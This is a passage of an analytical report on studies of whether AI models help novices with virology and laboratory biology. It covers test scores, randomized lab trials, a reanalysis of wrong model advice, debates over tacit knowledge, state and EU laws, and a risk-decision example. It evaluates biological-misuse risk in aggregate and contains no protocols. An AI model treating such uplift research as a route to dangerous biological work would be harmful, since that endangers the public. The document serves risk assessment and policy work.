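Rounding can explain the remaining gap. For example, accuracies of 17.7% and 4.9% would give an odds ratio of about 4.2. "About three and a half times as accurate" would therefore have been a better summary, and "a gain of about 12 percentage points" would have been more informative.

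The correction doesn't change the conclusion that models helped. If the control group's accuracy was 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the control group's, which is a substantial gain even at the low end.

Others have repeated the headline claim without correcting it. Chan and colleagues give the 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, rounds it to "roughly 4x more accurate". Describing an odds ratio this way would mislead much more on an easier task. On one of the programming tasks, the average score was 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. The first score is 4.7 times the second, but if these were success rates, the odds ratio would be more than 17.

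### The task set where models did not help

Long-Form Virology was the longest task and the only one on which access to models did not improve scores. The control group scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. Participants had to interpret the paper but didn't have to find it, so there was less for a model to help with. Consistent with this explanation, one control participant felt that a model was less necessary here than on tasks that involved searching for information.

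If the explanation is right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from models finding and condensing the right source. That would still matter for misuse, because a novice working alone would not know which paper to look for. But the advantage would shrink once someone had a good document.

The study did not test this explanation, which would have required withholding the paper from some participants, and others are possible. In separate runs without people, two of the four models tested refused most or all of the requests in this task, so refusals may have held participants back. The instructions for human participants also left out a required section, although the graders allowed for this in their scores. The study lists only 15 participants for the task, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

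### Why models alone often did better

On most task sets, the best model available to the novices scored higher alone than the novices did using models. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%.

One reason is that the novices had several models and no reliable way of telling which was right. Suppose one model answers half of the questions correctly and two others answer 30%. Someone who always follows the first will score 50%, but someone who picks one of the three at random will score about 37%. In the study, about half of those with models expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and 83% tried to verify what a model had told them. A novice who can't judge the evidence may replace a correct answer with a wrong one after checking it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

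Participants may also have misjudged what the models were good for. They most often named explaining concepts and retrieving information as the most useful kinds of help, and only 12% named detecting errors. But access to models increased the correction of major errors more clearly than it increased independent research or explanation, and Zhang and colleagues think error correction may account for more of the gain.

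These findings about behaviour are less certain than the scores. A language model labelled the participants' notes, and it recorded model refusals for 22% of the control group, who had no model. The published percentages also can't be simple shares of people, because two of them, 2.6% and 3.9%, differ by 1.3 points, while one person out of 57 is 1.8 points. Some participants apparently count more than once. The same labels produced the study's finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. This is weaker evidence than if they had reported that the safeguards were easy to deal with.

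The one clear exception to the pattern was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended problems. But the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, so the 6.7-point lead amounts to about one question.

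The gap between novices using models and models working alone is a problem of elicitation, meaning that novices don't get everything the models can provide. A model's score alone can therefore overstate how much it would help a novice, and a trial with novices can understate how much it would help someone better at using it. The gap could shrink without users improving if models take over more of the work and people have fewer chances to interfere.

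The present size of the gap between novices using models and models alone is unknown. *Bio hazards*, a press article, compares the novices' 28% on the VCT with scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, which are much newer than the ones the novices used. A fairer comparison is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which scored 43.8%.

### Whether the novices reached expert level

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' performance as often reaching "expert or super-expert levels". This is correct as a description of the scores, but several features of the comparison favoured the novices.

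The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 on the VCT. This weakens the comparison between them, because the experts might have improved with another hour. The extra time does not explain the uplift, since the control group had just as long and scored 5.1%. The study also did not test experts who could use models. They might have scored higher still, because they would have been better able to notice a wrong answer.

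The novices' lead over the experts on the VCT was also small, at 5.5 percentage points on a sample of 60 questions. Even if the novices' 120 answers had been independent, chance alone could have moved their score by about eight points in either direction. The answers came from the same ten people, so they were not independent, and the uncertainty is probably larger. It is safer to say that novices with models performed about as well as the experts on this test.

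Some of the questions were available online, so a model might have seen them during training. Control participants could also have found them with a search engine, so the effect on the measured uplift is hard to predict. The participants also knew whether they had a model, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. After each task, the researchers asked the control group which obstacles a model might have helped them overcome. People who know they are missing a useful tool may give up sooner, especially if they had it for the previous question. This could have lowered the control group's scores, though it is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the VCT.

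The participants' overconfidence is another reason not to equate their scores with expertise. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. The figure for the control group was about 35%, so models did improve people's judgement of their own answers. But novices who are wrong more than half the time when they are certain are poorly placed to act on a model's output. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot tell whether a model's instructions contain a critical error.

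### Access to knowledge and ability in a laboratory

The study provides much better evidence of uplift than the exercises of 2023 and 2024. It had a control group, the gain was large, and the confidence interval excluded "no effect" by a wide margin. The study is also relevant to Deborah Raji's objection that chatbots only repeat what anyone can find on Google. The control group could use Google for up to an hour and a half per question but got about 95% of the VCT questions wrong.

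That comparison somewhat favours the models, because the VCT's writers tried to choose questions that a web search could not answer. A test of ordinary textbook questions would probably have shown a smaller ratio. The result is still strong evidence that models can give novices specialised knowledge they would not otherwise find.

Zhang and colleagues write that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", but their tests can measure only the weak kind of tacit knowledge. Nobody in the study handled equipment, and the questions described what was going wrong in an experiment, so participants didn't have to recognise it themselves.

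The researchers acknowledge that their tasks were purely digital, and say that how the results carry over to a laboratory is an urgent, open question. In a laboratory trial that appeared the same month, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion rates between novices with and without models.

*From Protocol to Pipette* interprets the two studies as showing that the "cognitive bottlenecks" in dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones. It also describes a case neither study covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and leaves the physical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and performance at a computer would matter more. However, other people would have to agree to take on the work, and they might ask what it was for.

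### Replies and later comparisons

The study has drawn little detailed criticism in public. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of several chatbots, argues that the headline multiplier distracts from how low the scores remained. At 17% accuracy, more than four in five answers were wrong. The point is fair for any task that requires many correct steps in a row, but low accuracy is less reassuring when someone needs to solve one particular problem and can keep asking.

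The post also argues that only Long-Form Virology was sensitive enough to be clearly dual-use and likely to trigger a model's safeguards. If so, the lack of complaints about safeguards on the other tasks is unsurprising. This view is probably too narrow, since SecureBio chose the VCT's methods because they could be dual-use. But the post is right that the most sensitive task was the one with no measured gain.

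No replication with newer models appears to have been published. The nearest later comparison is Amazon's July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, which included 527 teams of non-experts and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In the biological part, 139 teams wrote plans with a pre-release model, with only a search engine, or first without the model and then with it. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

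The study found no "material uplift" in biology, which showed less concerning uplift than any of the other three fields. A material gain had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scoring range, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. The model may still have made a difference, because a moderate gain, or one that appeared only in new plans, would not have met this definition.

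Amazon's study also does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who scored answers to set questions and let people choose among models. Specialists in Amazon's study rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases, even though the novices' plans showed no material improvement. A novice can apparently receive expert-level instruction without producing a much better plan.

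## Laboratory trials and the dispute over why models helped little

Zhang and colleagues' novices did all their work at a computer. Few public studies have put novices in a laboratory and compared those with a language model to those without one. According to Hong and colleagues, the earlier studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

### A pilot with ten people

One of the small studies, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. All ten attempted the same safe, common genetic engineering task, which took about three days, and could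 try again if they failed.

On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished. After two attempts, four with ChatGPT and three without had finished. A chemical analysis then confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT had made no difference and the same four of the ten people would have finished on the first attempt anyway, at least three of those four would have been in the ChatGPT group by chance about one time in four.

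Staff also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word their next question to ChatGPT. This probably raised success in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that the results were consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to give a significant result.

Their observations of how people used the model are more informative than the totals. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The o1 version seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

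Romero-Severson and colleagues advised researchers to choose a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since an easy task leaves little room for uplift. The trial at Active Site, a research non-profit, met that condition, but almost nobody with a model completed the work either.

### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Of their 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Many were therefore new to the laboratory but not to biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

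The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group. Four people in that group later admitted they had occasionally used AI tools for study, but excluding these four did not change any conclusion.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Everyone had safety training, and everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

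The tasks were harmless proxies for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was success in all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

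| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The risk ratio is

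(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

### What nine successes can and cannot rule out

The interval includes both 1 and 2, so the trial rules out neither no effect nor a doubling. It also doesn't rule out that models considerably hindered people.

The trial had little power to detect a benefit, mainly because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of a significant result. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, meaning a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, the researchers would have needed roughly 300 people per group.

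Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with models had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and commentators would have described the trial as showing a slight benefit.

The trial was more informative about the absolute size of the effect. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, far below the 40.4% the planners had assumed. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of models on the success rate, from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. The results are therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models could not help a large share of novices complete this work in eight weeks.

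The ratio is much less certain but may matter more for estimating risk. If many people attempted something dangerous, a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12% would double the number who got through this stage, even though most would still fail.

### Signs of help with parts of the work

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). The second result is significant by the usual standard, but it would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks the researchers tested separately, which would require a P value of 0.0125 or less. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

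Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can complete the fifth step of a task without the first four, so a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead. In a statistical analysis that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that language models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

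After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned, or post hoc, analysis. They used a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effect sizes are given the data and starting assumptions, and allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the Bayesian model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range and about an 85% chance of being above 1.

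This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, because it uses far more of the data than the nine full successes. It deserves less confidence than a planned analysis, although several alternative models gave similar overall estimates. The 1.42 refers to success on a whole task, but *From Protocol to Pipette* describes it as an improvement in step-by-step progress. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

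### A result that surprised the forecasters

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

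The virologists were furthest from the truth, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. With only 17 virologists, the difference could be due to chance. Although the virologists knew the work best, they overestimated even the novices who had no model. They may have forgotten how hard the basics once were, and may also have underestimated how difficult it is to start without any instructions.

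Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems reasonable, since the trial made a large effect less likely but did not rule out a moderate one.

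### Wrong advice in one task

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of why the models had helped so little. They studied the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose their materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

The original paper reported that 60 people in the model group requested materials and that 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 people succeeded, or 21% of the 56. It therefore looked as if nearly everyone had known what to do and most had then failed at the lab work.

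But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose a method that could not work. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

| | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Went to the bench with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
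| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

The recount changes the explanation for most of the failures. In the original figures, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed had chosen the right ones, so the practical work seemed to be the obstacle. In the new figures, 31 of the 48 had a plan that would have failed however well they carried it out. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the models' frequent incorrect advice may partly explain why they helped so little. Hong and colleagues had already noticed the frequent errors in this task, and that people with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

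Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the reanalysis cannot show what the other 31 people would have done with a workable plan. If they had succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who had one, there would have been about 13 more successes. But people who choose a workable plan may also be more careful at the bench, so the true number could be much lower, even zero. Some participants may also have ignored good advice or given a model too little information. Practical skill remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

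These figures cover only the model group. People in the control group may also have chosen badly, and better planning might have helped them too. Estimating how much uplift the wrong advice concealed would require the same recount for both groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 avoid several important mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know which details to include. Only another trial with people could measure whether the better advice improves results at the bench.

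### Whether tacit knowledge is the barrier

Many people thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't provide. Some of the evidence fits this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

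Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues more broadly that individuals, teams and organisations each hold different kinds of tacit knowledge, and that no single person can have all of it. It adds that most assessments of new technology look only at the first stage of making a weapon, although each later stage requires different skills. On this view, even a novice who had completed every task in the trial would have been far from having a weapon.

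That is a good reason not to treat success in the trial as a measure of the danger. But it doesn't explain why so few people succeeded, because the trial did not include the later stages or require a team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot recognise a model's mistakes explains more. The reanalysis supports it, since many participants began their lab work with a plan that could not work. Unlike a lack of manual skill, though, this obstacle would shrink if the models made fewer mistakes.

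In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Drawing on the experience of SecureBio's scientists, they estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol or recognise a common failure takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it.

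The trial partly tests these estimates. Within eight weeks, 78% of the control group mastered pipetting and 55% succeeded at cell culture, without a teacher or a language model. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. These success rates are good evidence for Jia and colleagues' claim about basic skills. But only 18% of the control group succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, so basic skills were not enough for most people to complete the whole sequence in the time they had.

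Jia and colleagues also point to the thousands of students who take part in the biological engineering competition each year. Jefferson and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same competition. It shows that students can learn such skills with guidance from experienced scientists, but it is weaker evidence about someone who has to learn alone and in secret.

To argue against the importance of tacit knowledge, Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. The example shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills. But it comes from chemistry, where nobody has to keep cells alive, and it is impossible to tell from a single success how many others tried and failed.

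New technology may also reduce the skill users need. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes a system from Stanford and Princeton that tracks a scientist's hands through a camera and warns them before they make a mistake. Such a system could provide some of the correction that a mentor can give but a typed conversation cannot. The volunteers at Los Alamos found an earlier form of visual assistance distracting and sometimes wrong, so the new system's usefulness to novices needs testing.

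*From Protocol to Pipette* suggested that an automated laboratory could do the practical work for the user. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses one such laboratory, AutoDNA in Shanghai, where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and repaired some faults, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner concludes that such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need, but that the AutoDNA paper does not measure how much they help novices or show that novices could do dangerous work with them.

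### Whether the models were too weak

The other common explanation is that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The reanalysis is the best evidence for this, because it identifies particular mistakes that newer models no longer make. Ellison and colleagues also found recent gains on difficult benchmark tasks, which supports the same explanation. Participants got the newest models in the trial late, with GPT-5 available from the 28th day of the study period and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week.

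However, models of the same generation already outscored virologists on written tests, and Zhang and colleagues found that they greatly improved novices' performance on tasks done at a computer. If scores that high did not produce a clear benefit in the laboratory, higher ones might not either. Newer models also have weaknesses that matter in laboratory work. Reilly and colleagues found, for example, that they have trouble choosing the next experiment.

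A related explanation is that participants used the models badly. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. But Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between success at cell culture and either how much participants used the models or how many images they uploaded.

This weakens the explanation but does not refute it. People who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from asking them. The amount of use is also a poor measure of its quality, because someone who asks one precise question may learn more than someone who asks ten vague ones. Only a trial that randomly assigned some participants to better training in using models could separate these possibilities.

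The trial may also have differed from real misuse in ways that hid or exaggerated the effect. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real effects. Participants could not study the tasks at home, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do. But the researchers gave them a working laboratory and the necessary supplies, paid them and did not require them to hide their work.

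### Whether to test novices or experts

A third view is that the trial studied the wrong people. Chan and colleagues noted that people with training can ask better questions and judge the answers. Trained people should therefore be able to use a model's new ability before novices can. If so, by the time a trial detects uplift in novices, people with more training may have had the same help for months or years. The most worrying user might be someone with a biology degree who lacks one piece of knowledge.

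The best argument for continuing to study novices is that they far outnumber specialists. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 50,000 of them specialists, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm. About 50 adults would want to do so, but there would be only a one-in-twenty chance that even one of them was a specialist. An individual specialist would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same total risk.

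The risks from the two groups would be about equal if a specialist had a 10% chance of success and a novice 0.01%, and that ratio is not absurd. The calculation also assumes that intent is equally common in both groups, which nobody has established. It is more useful for showing that a small rise in novices' chances could matter a great deal, because it would apply to so many people. A trial of 153 people cannot detect a small rise.

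The Active Site trial provides little evidence about whether training increases uplift. Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of models on cell culture depended on participants' previous experience in biology. But the trial only accepted people with at most two weeks of laboratory experience, so even the most experienced participants were beginners.

Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and vary so much in skill that a small trial could easily put the better scientists in one group. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Each expert then serves as their own comparison, although the first task may teach them something that helps with the second.

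Experts would also complete many standard tasks without help, so a useful trial would need harder ones, such as designing something new. Success at such tasks is difficult to define, and the safety risks are greater. Righetti thinks these problems can be solved and argues that researchers should start piloting such studies now. Developers have tested experts on written plans, but no public trial appears to have measured how much models help trained biologists in the laboratory.

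The novice trial was still worth running, despite the case for studying experts. It measured how many beginners can do this work with the internet alone, which had not been known. Researchers needed that figure to learn how far off their own assumptions were.

### The lack of newer trials

By early December 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with that year's models appears to have been published. In September, Chan and colleagues still relied on the 2025 trial when they described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. The most recent controlled laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year old and concerns models that developers have since replaced.

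The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and Righetti does not consider money the main obstacle to such trials. But the work occupied a team of four for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using the results to check whether faster tests measure the right things. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial.

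Researchers might learn little from repeating the trial at the same size. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% in 2030. If 6.6% of the control group succeeded again, researchers would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the difference predicted for 2030. They would need only about 60 per group if 25% of the model group succeeded.

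Researchers could also learn more from a small trial by dividing the work into separate parts and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing an earlier part, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Hong and colleagues did this only partly, since people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Fully separate parts would let researchers learn whether a model could help with the later parts, even for people who failed an earlier one.

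## How governments use the measurements, and what a sound result can decide

Without waiting for new laboratory trials, several governments now require AI developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including biological ones. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also examine models. The main laws let developers choose their own biology tests. Even an excellent test would not be enough to decide policy, because the right policy also depends on who would misuse a model, how much harm they would cause, how well safeguards work and what they cost.

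### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. In effect, the law makes the thresholds that companies had set for themselves binding, but it doesn't specify which tests they must run or what score is too high.

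California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. One route it lists is a model giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. But it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, which makes a kind of internet comparison part of the law. This exclusion could lead to the same dispute as the MIT exercise did, because every fact in a model's answer may be public even if nobody has published the combination.

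The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A capable model trained more efficiently could fall outside it, however well it scored on a biology test.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

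The European Union goes further on testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks they find. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to report the results to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way.

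| Rule or body | Testing | Disclosure | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer follows its own published framework | Framework and risk summaries to the public, incidents to the state | Developer must say what part outsiders played |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer sets its own framework | Framework to the public, incidents to the state | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
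| EU AI Act and code | Required by the Act | Mainly to the AI Office | Independent evaluators in most cases, for signatories |
| UK AI Security Institute | Institute runs its own tests | Shares results with companies and governments, publishes some | Institute is itself the outside tester |
| US federal government | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

An audit can establish that a company ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly, but it doesn't improve a poor test. An auditor who checked only whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the fivefold threshold in Anthropic's trial would have found nothing wrong, even though that threshold may have been impossible to reach.

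### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute assesses whether advanced models could enable harm and passes its findings to developers, British officials and allied governments. It is not a regulator, and the developer still decides whether to release the model. Its December 2025 trends report included results from people as well as from question sets. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the institute's finding that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task as those with only the internet.

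This is evidence of uplift because the comparison is with the internet, but Transformer's summary does not give the control group's success rate, so the gain in percentage points is unclear. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to the real world, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

In the United States, the corresponding body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the federal system as voluntary consultations between AI companies and officials, and reports growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, complained that no federal policy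 requires frontier models to be evaluated for biological risks serious enough to threaten national security (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). His criticism of federal policy is fair, though it leaves out the state laws.

In 2024, Inglesby and several co-authors proposed a stronger system, in which federal officials would review the most concerning biological AI models before release. They compared it to existing American controls on sensitive research. Such a review would give test results direct legal force, so the government would have to decide in advance which results should stop a release.

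### When a test should change the decision

Peppin and colleagues argued that judging whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test that account. A policy decision requires more than that, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model without safeguards would cause 20 units of harm. Safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent all of it. If the government never requires safeguards, the expected cost is

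0.20 × 20 = 4

If it always requires them, the cost is 1, so always requiring them is much better.

Now suppose that a test becomes available. It misses a quarter of dangerous models and wrongly flags a tenth of safe ones. If the government requires safeguards only for models that the test flags, the costs are

Harm from missed models = 0.20 × 0.25 × 20 = 1.00

Safeguards on flagged models = (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.10) × 1 = 0.23

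Total = 1.23

This is more than 1, so the government should ignore the test and guard every model. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 6.5%. But on these figures, safeguards are worth having whenever that chance is above 5% (1 ÷ 20), so a pass would not change the decision.

If a better test missed only a tenth of dangerous models, the harm from missed models would fall to 0.40, the cost of safeguards would rise slightly to 0.26, and the total would be 0.66. A model that passed would have only a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, so the government could reasonably decide not to require safeguards for it.

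Reducing false alarms would help much less. If the first test never flagged a safe model but still missed a quarter of the dangerous ones, acting on its results would give an expected loss of 1.15, still worse than always guarding. Yet researchers usually design trials with a stricter limit on false alarms than on misses. A trial with the customary 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm would give an expected loss of exactly 1, no better than having no test.

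The right decision can also change while the test stays the same. The table shows the expected loss from each policy under different assumptions. The "better test" is the one that misses a tenth of dangerous models.

| What changes | Never guard | Always guard | Follow the first test | Follow the better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Harm is 10, not 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
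| Safeguards cost 3, not 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.69 | 1.18 |
| Safeguards prevent only half the harm | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
| Chance of danger is 50%, not 20% | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.93 | 1.50 |

The first test becomes worth following if the harm is only half as large, but even the better test isn't worth following if the model is much more likely to be dangerous before testing. Two governments could therefore accept the same trial result, reason correctly and still adopt opposite policies.

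The example understates the difficulty because it assumes the government knows how often the test misses a dangerous model. Measuring that rate directly would require a set of models already known to be dangerous, and nobody has one. Developers can estimate how often a test misses a given difference in scores, but that is only part of what the government needs to know.

### Who would misuse a model

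The figure of 20 units of harm in the example combines several estimates, including how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. No biology test measures how many people would attempt an attack, so evidence about that has to come from intelligence services, the police and the companies that can see how people use their models.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, gave an annual speech on threats to the country on 13 October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that he said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, though this had not yet happened. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) adds that he worried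 about fairly unsophisticated people gaining new capabilities if governments did not put effective "guardrails" in place.

The speech's one claim about actual behaviour was that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. So some people who want to cause harm do turn to AI, but McCallum is not reported as saying that any of them had asked about biology. MI5 may have secret evidence about that, but the public has only his judgement. That is a reason to take the concern seriously, but it doesn't provide a number for a calculation like the one above.

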